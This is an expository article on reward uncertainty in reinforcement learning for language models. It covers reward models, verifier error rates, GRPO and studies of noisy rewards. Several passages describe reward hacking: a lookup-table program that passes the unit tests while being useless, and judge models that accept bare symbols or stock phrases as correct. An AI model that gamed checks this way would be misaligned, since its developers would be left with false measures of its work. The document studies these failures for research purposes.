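# Reward uncertainty in reinforcement learning: noisy, learned and costly rewards, and how they are estimated

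## How a reward signal trains a policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Engineers first used the method for control problems and games. Since about 2022, it has also been a standard late stage in training the large language models behind chatbots and coding tools.

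Reward uncertainty arises because the score an agent receives may differ from the score its designer intended. A sensor can misread, a rater can click the wrong button, a test suite can miss a bug, and a statistical model of human taste can misjudge a kind of answer that was absent from its training data. Some rewards arrive late, or cost too much to collect for every action. Researchers study how far to trust a given reward, and whether to correct it, discount it or pay for a better one. The intended reward, r*, is the score a fully informed designer would give an outcome. The proxy reward, r~, is the only score used in training.

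### Action, reward, update

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat to introduce the basic reinforcement learning loop. The state is the room temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. At first it is close to random, and the temperature swings widely. Over many rounds, turning the heater on in a cold room earns more reward than leaving it off, so updates to the policy make that choice more likely.

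An agent that acts many times in a row needs a way to add its rewards up. The return is their sum, usually with a discount factor gamma between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

return = r(0) + gamma × r(1) + gamma² × r(2) + …

Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards averaged over everything that might happen when the agent follows that policy. With a discount factor, gamma, of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 times as much as an immediate one.

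Language models fit a simplified version of this scheme. The prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over responses. The only reward comes at the end, so the return equals that reward and no discounting is needed.

How does a score change a policy with billions of parameters? The usual answer is the policy gradient. The expected reward is a sum over all possible responses, each one's probability times its reward, and the parameters affect only the probabilities. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. That small identity turns the gradient of the whole sum into an average over responses drawn from the policy itself, so a computer can estimate it by sampling some responses and scoring them. For each sampled response the update is

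change in parameters ∝ (reward − baseline) × gradient of log policy(response | prompt)

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes this response more likely. The factor in front determines whether the update moves along that direction or against it, and how far. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities sum to one, but makes the estimate much less noisy. With the average reward as the baseline, the difference is the advantage, and the update raises the probability of responses that scored better than average and lowers the probability of those that scored worse.

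The rule needs only the reward's value, not its formula or derivative, so a rater's click or a pass/fail result can serve as the reward. For the same reason, an incorrect reward of 1 changes the parameters exactly as much as a correct one would.

### Rewards from code, from tests and from people

For the thermostat, a programmer writes the reward as a line of code and a thermometer supplies the measurement. CartPole, a classic exercise in which a cart must keep a pole upright, also has a programmed reward, which is 1 for every step on which the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stays on its track. A programmed reward works well when the goal is easy to state and measure. It is much harder to write a formula that measures how good an explanation is or how well a program is designed.

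The running example from here on is a coding assistant, a language model that receives a request for a program and returns code. Its reward comes from two sources, unit tests and human raters. One of its prompts, adapted from Lambert, asks for a function fib(n) that returns the nth Fibonacci number, starting from fib(0) = 0 and fib(1) = 1. The intended reward r* is high for code that is correct for every n, runs in reasonable time and is easy to read.

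The unit tests are a verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects a response. Here they run the code and check whether fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1 and fib(10) is 55. The reward is 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise, though some set-ups give partial credit for the share of tests passed. For mathematics, the verifier may extract the final answer and compare it with the known one. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and developers used it to build the "reasoning" models that appeared from late 2024 on.

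A verifier can make two kinds of error. If the assistant returns a lookup table that gives 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10 and nothing for any other input, the code passes every test but is useless, and the result is a false positive. If the assistant returns correct code but the test machine times out because it is busy with other jobs, the result is a false negative. The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects.

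Both rates are conditional on whether the response is actually correct, so the share of accepted programs that are wrong also depends on how often the assistant writes correct ones. Suppose a verifier has a false-positive rate of 25% and a false-negative rate of 5%. If 60 of 100 programs are correct, it accepts 57 correct programs and 10 wrong ones, so about 15% of the programs it rewards are wrong. If only 20 of 100 are correct, the same verifier accepts 19 correct programs and 20 wrong ones, so more than half of the programs it rewards are wrong.

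The tests don't measure some qualities of a solution. One correct solution to the Fibonacci prompt has the function call itself twice, for n − 1 and n − 2, and another uses a loop. Both pass all three tests, but the recursive version needs tens of billions of calls to compute fib(50), and most programmers would prefer the loop. To collect such judgments, developers show raters two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, notes that people find comparing two answers easier than writing an ideal one.

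### Turning comparisons into scores

Raters cannot compare every response a model produces during training. Developers therefore train a reward model, a network that predicts a score for any prompt and response, and use its scores in place of the raters' judgments. It is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method ChatGPT largely followed, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and then 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

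The link between scores and choices is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If the two versions have equal scores, the model predicts that raters are equally likely to choose either. If the loop scores 2 and the recursive version scores 1, it predicts that raters will choose the loop 73% of the time and the recursive version 27% of the time. The lower-scoring version still gets chosen sometimes because the model treats choices as noisy readings of the underlying scores.

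Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each comparison the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the loop and 1.31 if the rater picks the recursive version. The less expected choice also produces a larger correction, because the slope of the loss with respect to the score gap is 0.73 for the recursive version and 0.27 for the loop. Liu and colleagues show that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, the procedure is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

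The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so comparison data cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. Because raters compare responses to the same prompt, the offset can also differ between prompts without affecting the fit. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another. This is mostly harmless for training, because the baseline in the policy gradient subtracts the offset.

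The scores also don't indicate how much evidence supports them. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring that evidence, notes that the standard set-up predicts a single number and ignores the uncertainty that comes from training on a finite set of comparisons. A reward model returns the same kind of number for an unfamiliar style of program as for one that raters have judged a thousand times.

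### Keeping the policy near its starting point

A language model enters this stage already able to write, and unrestrained pursuit of r~ can wreck that ability or lead to overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the intended reward falls. Developers often add a charge for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

maximise: expected r~ − beta × KL(policy, reference)

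KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient beta sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −beta turns it into the task of minimising the average of log(policy / reference) − r~/beta. Up to a constant, that average is itself a KL divergence, between the policy and a reweighted copy of the reference. It reaches its minimum of zero when the two are identical, so the best policy is

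best policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r~(x, y) / beta) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities either, because Z(x) cancels it.

An example shows how strongly beta matters. Suppose the assistant has only two candidate programs. The reference policy produces the poor one, with reward 0, 90% of the time and the better one, with reward 1, 10% of the time.

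| beta | Probability of the better program at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% |

The same exponential applies to errors in the reward. If r~ overrates one response by 0.5, the error multiplies that response's odds relative to any other by exp(0.5/beta), which is 2.7 when beta is 0.5 and about 148 when beta is 0.1. With a small beta, the policy therefore learns more from the reward, including its errors. The formula describes an ideal end point that real training only approaches. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty, and for them the formula shows little more than the direction in which the reward pushes the policy.

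### Scoring responses in groups

The policy gradient still needs a baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that InstructGPT used, gets one from a second network, often about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the return. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, replaced that network with simple arithmetic. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and computes

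advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the coding assistant writes four programs for the Fibonacci prompt and the tests return 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5. Each score lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 when calculated by dividing by the number of responses, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). The advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes every token of the first and fourth programs more likely and every token of the other two less likely. A cap inherited from PPO limits how much a single round of updates can gain by shifting any token's probability.

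Because advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, the same reward can produce different advantages in different groups. If only one of the four programs passes, its advantage is +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. A rare success on a hard prompt is therefore reinforced more strongly than a common success on a medium one. Researchers disagree about whether this is desirable, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation. When all four pass or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the advantages are zero, so the rewards for that prompt provide no learning signal. *RePO* (2025) describes this as a particular problem for tasks that are far too easy or far too hard.

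A scoring error also changes the advantages of the other programs in the group. If the second program is the lookup table and the tests wrongly accept it, the scores are 1, 1, 0, 1. The three accepted programs now get +0.58 each and the rejected one gets −1.73. The update reinforces the useless program as strongly as the two correct ones, whose advantage has fallen by about two fifths.

Shao and colleagues used groups of 64 responses, scored them with a reward model, and set beta to 0.04. Training on about 144,000 questions raised their 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

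A reward can also improve a model's output without training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses, a reward model or verifier scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. If the assistant solves a problem 20% of the time and the scorer never errs, best-of-16 succeeds about 97% of the time, because sixteen independent attempts all fail only 2.8% of the time. If the scorer is imperfect, the response with the highest r~ may be the lookup table. Although the parameters don't change, the distribution of delivered answers moves away from the reference policy, and it moves further as n grows. Researchers can measure this shift as a KL divergence, which lets them compare best-of-n with PPO or GRPO on the same scale.

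## What makes a reward uncertain

Reward uncertainty is doubt about the rule that assigns rewards, that is, about how far r~ departs from r* for a given response. It is different from variation in the reward between attempts. The coding assistant may fail the Fibonacci prompt on one attempt and solve it on the next, but if the tests are sound, both scores are correct and the variation comes from the policy's own sampling. Similarly, a game that pays a dollar for each spot on a die has a known rule even though the next payout is unknown. Training already handles such variation because the expected return is an average over outcomes. A reward that arrives late can also be accurate, even if it is unclear which action led to it.

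### Noise, missing data and the wrong model

Suppose a reward model predicts that a rater will choose program A over program B with probability 60%. Raters may really be that unpredictable on this pair, or the model may have been trained on too few similar programs to make a more confident prediction. The first kind of uncertainty, randomness in the feedback itself, is called aleatoric, and knowing more about the reward does not remove it. Uncertainty from too little data is called epistemic, and the right new labels would reduce it.

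*RewardUQ* gives the standard way to separate the two. Let Y be 1 if the rater picks A and 0 if the rater picks B. Now consider all the reward models that fit the existing labels, weighted by how plausible they are. Each gives its own probability p that the rater picks A, and

variance of Y = variance of p across the models + average of p × (1 − p)

The variance of p is the epistemic part, and the average of p × (1 − p) is the aleatoric part. If p is 0.6 under every plausible model, the epistemic part is zero and the aleatoric part is 0.24. If p is 0.9 under half of the models and 0.3 under the other half, the average is still 0.6 and the total is still 0.24, but 0.09 of it is epistemic, and labels on similar programs would show which half is right. A parallel formula uses entropy instead of variance and measures the epistemic part as the information one more label would give about the model's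 parameters, which in the second example is 0.30 of the total 0.97 bits. Nobody can list every plausible model, so researchers often approximate the set with an ensemble of separately trained models.

Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed form of the reward or feedback and the real one. The formula doesn't capture it because both parts describe uncertainty within one family of models. The Bradley-Terry model, for instance, gives each response a single score, so no set of scores can fit raters who mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. As labels accumulate, the plausible models converge on the best fit the family allows, so the epistemic part shrinks to zero even though the error remains.

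What counts as noise also depends on the assumed model. *RewardUQ* treats the score as fixed and attributes all the randomness to the rater's choice. Some researchers instead let the score vary around a mean, which moves the predicted preference towards 50% as the spread grows. If raters judge differently on Mondays, that variation counts as noise unless the model includes the date as an input.

| | More labels of the same kind | Better labels | A different model |
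|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | They average out the noise in the estimated reward, but the next label is as unpredictable as before | Yes, from clearer instructions or more careful raters | Only if it receives an input that explains the variation |
| Epistemic | Yes, if they cover the responses in doubt | Yes, since each label carries more information | Partly, since a better starting model needs fewer labels |
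| Misspecification | No | Only if they record something the old labels left out | Yes, if its form is closer to the truth |

### Raters who err, tire and disagree

*TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, found that pairs of human annotators agreed almost 80% of the time on 300 items, compared with 60% to 75% in other work it cites and the 50% expected if both chose at random. Language models that labelled the same items agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but they were not necessarily more accurate, because models can share mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an analysis by Kohli in which nine frontier judge models together provided only about two independent votes.

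People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases, but in only 17 of 29 cases (58.6%) where their first preference had been slight. The sample is small, so the overall figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Still, the researchers considered slight preferences too unreliable to include when they tested reward models.

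Only some of this inconsistency is random. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several influences on a rater's choice, including fatigue, expertise, culture, the wording of instructions, the design of the interface and a tendency to find longer answers more helpful. Preference datasets typically record the prompt, the responses, the choice and often the time, but not the rater's condition. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that standard reward modelling therefore treats any shift in that condition as noise around a fixed preference. But if tired raters start to prefer shorter programs, their errors all favour shorter programs, and more labels from tired raters will not cancel them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels express a stable preference, some a weak one that the rater forms on the spot, and some no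 preference at all. More careful rating would not improve the last kind, because the rater has no preference to report.

The cost of collecting votes adds epistemic uncertainty. Even 100 independent votes on one pair of programs give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, barely enough to tell a 60–40 split from an even one. No developer buys 100 votes for every pair, so a reward model has to generalise from similar pairs. It generalises worst to responses unlike any that raters have judged, and reinforcement learning tends to produce such responses.

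### What a 60–40 split can mean

Suppose 60% of raters choose program A over program B. Each rater may slightly prefer A but often choose B. Or 60% may always prefer A, say because it is terse, while 40% always prefer B because it has comments. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third possibility, that many raters see no difference but the interface forces them to pick. These cases call for different responses, as the table shows.

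| Who the raters are | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One population, each choosing A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | Average more votes |
| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 48% | 0% | Personalise, or decide whose preference counts |
| 20% always choose A, 80% have no preference and guess | 48% | 40% | Allow ties, or ask a more specific question |

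Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices, one per rater, cannot distinguish such cases. If two populations produce the same overall split, any test on those choices gives the wrong verdict at least half the time for one of them. Collecting more votes only makes the estimate of the 60% more precise.

Asking the same people twice breaks the tie. Code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let m be a rater's average answer over many repetitions. Persistent disagreement, tau, is the variance of m across raters. It obeys

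P(two raters disagree) − P(one rater disagrees with himself or herself) = tau / 2

For the two opposed groups m is +1 or −1 with mean 0.2, so tau is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and the gap is 0.48, as in the table. A "no preference" button measures the remaining quantity, the share of raters who are guessing.

Both disagreement rates have to come from the same comparisons. Subtracting the 32% self-disagreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* from the roughly 20% disagreement between people in *TaP* would give a negative variance, which is impossible. The formula also assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given the rater's tastes, so raters who remember their first answer will look more stable than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated raters, where at most 64 repeats per question, together with 512 single votes and a sample that allowed ties, were enough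 to pick the right response reliably. Their worst-case guarantee at the same margins would require about 9,000 repeats of a single question for 95% confidence.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the rater but is missing from the model's input, such as which group the rater belongs to. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that information about a grant for low-income students has a value of 10 for the 20% of users who need it and −1 for the other 80%. Its average value is +1.2, but four out of five comparisons favor leaving it out.

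They prove that, with unlimited data on randomly drawn pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another from the pool. This voting score ignores how much each win matters to the voter. If hidden context adds independent noise of the same shape to every response, the ranking still matches a ranking by average value. But no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average value. The grant example is therefore a case of misspecification, and fixing it requires a different kind of data, such as ratings of how much the information matters or a record of who is asking.

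Distributional preference learning is meant to detect the problem. The reward model predicts a mean and a spread for each response instead of a single score, and training fits both to make the recorded choices probable. Unlike epistemic uncertainty, the spread need not vanish with infinite data. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text of the responses explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness labels alone, 77% for the harmlessness labels alone, and 53% when the researchers mixed the two without marking which was which. A wide spread suggests hidden context but does not identify its source, because the definition of hidden context also covers a rater's random lapses.

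When developers do know who gave each label, epistemic uncertainty can differ from person to person. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study systems in which a language model predicts most people's choices from their profiles and humans supply the rest. The predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. The researchers prove that spending a budget to maximise average accuracy can leave one group badly served even when the same budget could have met every group's minimum.

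### Wrong keys, strict checkers and thin tests

In mathematics and code, the answer key or the tests can be wrong, and so can the program that checks responses against them. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 random items from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and had to correct 372 (62%). They also re-examined a mathematics dataset that earlier researchers had deliberately filled with wrong answers, and removed 16.4% of it because the "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one. In other cases, the comparison program had treated equal expressions as different.

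Answer keys can also go out of date. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) checks decisions against a rulebook written as code. An outdated copy missing one rule gave the wrong decision in about 10% of 124,416 situations.

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three common checkers on a strong reasoning model's answers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers. That share rose to 22% on a harder set of problems and to more than 40% on general science.

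*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a figure that sounds much worse: of 226,000 answers that one checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct. This is a share of rejections, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. The two results are compatible. If a model is right 80% of the time, and its checker rejects 14% of correct answers and all wrong ones, then out of every 100 answers the checker rejects 20 wrong ones and about 11 correct ones, so 36% of its rejections are mistakes.

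Many of these mistakes have trivial causes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, reworded reference answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four checker configurations. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the reworded answers, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of them. For one configuration, 93% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. These percentages are useful for comparing checkers, but they don't predict error rates in training, because models don't produce every variant equally often.

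Unit tests more often err by accepting incorrect code than by rejecting correct code. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, cut measured success rates by up to 28.9%. Adding tests does not reliably fix this. In another audit they cite, 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution.

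### Judge models and moving targets

A judge model is a language model that decides whether a response is acceptable. It can recognise a correct answer in an odd format, but it may also accept a wrong one. One number combines the two kinds of error. Correct responses earn an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and wrong ones earn the false-positive rate. The gap between these averages is Youden's index, J:

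J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. Gupta and Joshi report measurements by Cai and colleagues on 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. On the same problems, a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. Learned verifiers can also be strict. In another study, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

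These rates also depend on which model wrote the answers being checked. *Variation in Verification* (2025) varied that model while keeping the verifier fixed. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of wrong answers that the verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the writing model got stronger. Huang and colleagues also found that rule-based checkers missed more correct answers from stronger models.

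Both experiments compare different models, whereas a reward model used in training scores a single policy that keeps changing. Xu and colleagues followed training runs and found that the share of prompts with at least one false rejection climbed to about half, but this share is cumulative and can only rise, so it is weak evidence that the checker got worse. Gupta and Joshi describe clearer evidence of drift, from a run that used the policy's own most common answer as the answer key. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the proxy reward kept rising. A learned reward model can similarly become less reliable without any change to its parameters, because its labels describe responses that the policy no longer writes. Labels on current responses would reduce this kind of uncertainty in a way that more labels on old responses would not.

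### Errors that a policy can learn

An error rate measures how often errors occur, but not which responses they affect. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if, given whether the response is correct, the error is independent of the prompt and the response. If a test machine has a one-in-twenty chance of timing out on any correct program, its errors are random and its error rates stay constant throughout training. If it times out mainly on slow but correct programs, the errors are systematic because they depend on a property of the response. The policy may then learn to avoid slow programs, which would lower the false-negative rate.

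One of Xin's checkers tolerates a relative difference of one part in 10,000, so it rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct value was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the correct value was 10,000 or more. Its overall acceptance rate for off-by-one answers, 16%, describes neither range. The checker also has no aleatoric uncertainty, since rerunning it on the same answer repeats the same mistake.

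A policy can exploit a systematic false positive if it can learn to trigger it. One example is the lookup table that passes all three Fibonacci tests. Judge models also make such errors. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, with no solution, raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Such an error matters only if the policy happens to find the trigger, in which case training can stall or collapse.

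### Choosing what counts as right

All these error rates require an agreed r*. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. A reward of 1 is accurate if r* covers only the final answer, but it is a false positive if r* also covers the reasoning. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measured how well a check of the outcome alone could rank a faithful explanation of a decision above an unfaithful one. The check chose wrongly 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. This is a serious fault if the system must justify its decisions, but it is irrelevant if the system only has to make them.

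The correct reward, r*, is also undefined for the raters who split 60–40. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that several responses to a prompt may be acceptable and that a reward model trained on pooled judgments can compress them into a single target. If 60% of programmers want terse code and 40% want comments, r* could be the majority's choice, the average benefit or a separate score for each user. Repeating questions can reveal the two groups, but the designer must choose one of these definitions before anyone can say which rewards are wrong.

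## How random reward errors slow or stop learning

A policy cannot learn to trigger or avoid random reward errors, so their effect depends mostly on how much of the intended signal remains when the policy gradient is averaged over many responses.

### Noise that averages to zero

Suppose a rater scores programs on a continuous scale, and each score equals the intended reward plus an independent error that averages zero. The policy gradient multiplies the reward, minus a baseline, by a direction that depends only on the response. The error therefore adds a term that averages zero, so the expected gradient stays the same.

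The variance grows, however. If the length of the direction vector is unrelated to the score, the noise multiplies the number of samples needed for a given precision by roughly

1 + (variance of the noise / variance of the intended reward)

Noise with the same standard deviation as the intended reward doubles the number of samples needed, and noise with twice that standard deviation multiplies it by five.

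GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which noise increases. In a large group, noise with the same standard deviation as the intended reward shrinks the expected advantage by about 30%. So with GRPO, even zero-mean noise makes updates smaller on average, as well as less precise.

### What binary errors leave of the signal

Errors in a pass/fail reward cannot average to zero for each response, because an error can only lower the reward of a correct program and only raise the reward of a wrong one. Let r* be 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, and write FPR and FNR for the false-positive and false-negative rates. The average rewards of the two kinds of program, which differ by J, then fit on one line:

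E[r~ | r*] = FPR + J × r*, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

The constant FPR raises every program's expected reward equally, so subtracting the group mean removes it and leaves the intended reward multiplied by J.

If a verifier has an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, J is 0.7. Correct programs then receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. If half the programs are correct, the mean reward is 0.45, so correct programs average 0.35 above the mean and wrong ones 0.35 below it. With a perfect verifier, both distances would be 0.5. The update still points the right way on average, but it is 70% as large as it would be with a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi note that the factor J is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the mean, and that GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another factor.

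### From one update to a whole training run

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this reasoning from a single update to a whole training run. Consider one prompt, and let p be the probability that the policy writes a wrong program. In the simplest version of their model, the policy has one adjustable number for this prompt, the log-odds of writing a wrong program. The argument has three steps:

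1. Averaged over correct and wrong programs, the policy gradient lowers the log-odds in proportion to p(1 − p) times the advantage gap, which is the average advantage of correct programs minus that of wrong ones.
2. A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.
3. Under random errors the advantage gap equals J / sigma(p), where sigma(p) is the standard deviation of the observed rewards.

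Together these give

rate of change of p = −(learning rate) × J / sigma(p) × p² × (1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is above 0, wrong programs become rarer until they vanish. If J is 0, the verifier accepts correct and wrong programs equally often, and p tends neither to rise nor to fall. If J is below 0, wrong programs become more common until they displace correct ones. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J changes the rate of learning but not its "fate", and they estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training required.

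That estimate is more accurate in the middle of training than at the end, because sigma(p) also depends on the errors. For the verifier with a J of 0.7, the formula gives a learning speed of 70% of the error-free speed when half the programs are correct, 47% when 90% are correct, and 17% when 99% are. Under a perfect verifier, when wrong programs are rare, the standard deviation of a group's rewards is small, which magnifies the penalty for a wrong program. False negatives keep the standard deviation large, so the magnification disappears. With any false negatives, cutting p from 1% to 0.1% eventually takes about ten times as much total training, compared with about three times as much without them.

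The conclusion about fate needs several idealised premises:

- Learning on one prompt does not affect any other prompt.
- Groups are large enough, and steps small enough, for averages to replace samples.
- J keeps the same sign throughout training.
- The policy writes a correct program at least occasionally, since nothing moves when p is exactly 1.
- The objective has no KL penalty.
- Training can continue indefinitely.

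Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba. They ran unit tests on each program the model wrote, then flipped the outcomes at chosen rates. In each run, the model trained on 10,239 Python problems twice, with programs in groups of eight and no KL penalty. The table gives the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs.

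| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. It is harder to judge whether noise changes where learning ends up, because training stopped after 1,410 steps with every noisy run below the clean one. The scores could reflect either slower progress towards the same end point or a permanently lower one.

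Accuracy also fell further at a J of −0.1 than the formula suggests. At the starting accuracy, the formula gives this run less than a third of the push it gives the weaker run at a J of 0.3, yet accuracy moved seven times as far. Rad and colleagues identify a possible cause: their software gives a reward of 0 to any response that exceeds the length limit. If a deteriorating model writes longer responses, more of its correct programs get a reward of 0, and J falls further.

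### Why false positives cost more at the same J

At a J of 0.3, the run with a verifier that rejects 70% of correct programs scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the run with one that accepts 70% of wrong programs. Rad and colleagues relate the gap to how fast errors vanish late in training, but that part of their theory favours the second verifier, which has no false negatives.

The standard deviation gives a better explanation. At the start, 87% of programs were wrong. A verifier that accepts most wrong programs produces a mixture of passes and failures, whereas a strict verifier, which makes only false negatives, produces a few passes, all for correct programs. The strict verifier's rewards have a smaller standard deviation, and dividing by it gives those passes more weight. In large groups, the formula makes the advantage gap 2.3 times as large for the strict verifier. In groups of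 eight, the same calculation makes the gap only about 25% larger, because most groups under the strict verifier contain no pass and provide no learning signal.

By the same formula, false positives do more harm than false negatives on hard problems and early in training, when the policy gets less than half its programs right. Once it gets more than half right, false negatives should do more harm. No experiment here tests this reversal directly.

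*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), an earlier study from outside language-model training, examined agents rewarded by vision-language models, which judge how well an image matches a written instruction. In tasks where success is rare, false positives lowered the final score more than false negatives did. This fits the same pattern, since success is again the minority outcome, although not all of the errors were random.

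### Flipping single results or whole groups

Rad and colleagues flipped each program's outcome independently. Real faults often affect several programs together, as when a broken test gives the wrong result for every program in a group. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compared four patterns of error on short Python problems with three tests each. The policy wrote 16 programs for each problem, and the outcomes formed a table with a row for each program and a column for each test. A program's reward was the share of its tests that passed.

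The researchers flipped 10% of outcomes in each pattern, drawing new errors each time a problem came up. They then scored the trained models on 90 held-out problems, using the correct tests. The scores below are from the final evaluation, with the number of training runs in brackets.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| The whole table | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
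| One test, for all 16 programs | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All three tests of one program | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| A single test of a single program | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

All four patterns have the same false-positive and false-negative rates, and therefore the same J, but errors that affected individual programs did more harm than errors shared across a group. Several of these figures come from only one or two runs.

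The algebra for a whole-table flip is short. Each reward r becomes 1 − r, so the group mean m becomes 1 − m, and each program's distance from the mean changes sign but not size. The standard deviation stays the same. If the four Fibonacci programs scored 1, 0, 0, 1, their advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1 become −1, +1, +1 and −1. With A for the clean advantage and p now standing for the probability of a flip,

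expected advantage = (1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At a flip rate of 10%, the expected advantage keeps its sign but shrinks to 80% of its clean value. This matches the J rule, since J equals 1 − 2p when both error rates are p, except that here the errors do not inflate the standard deviation.

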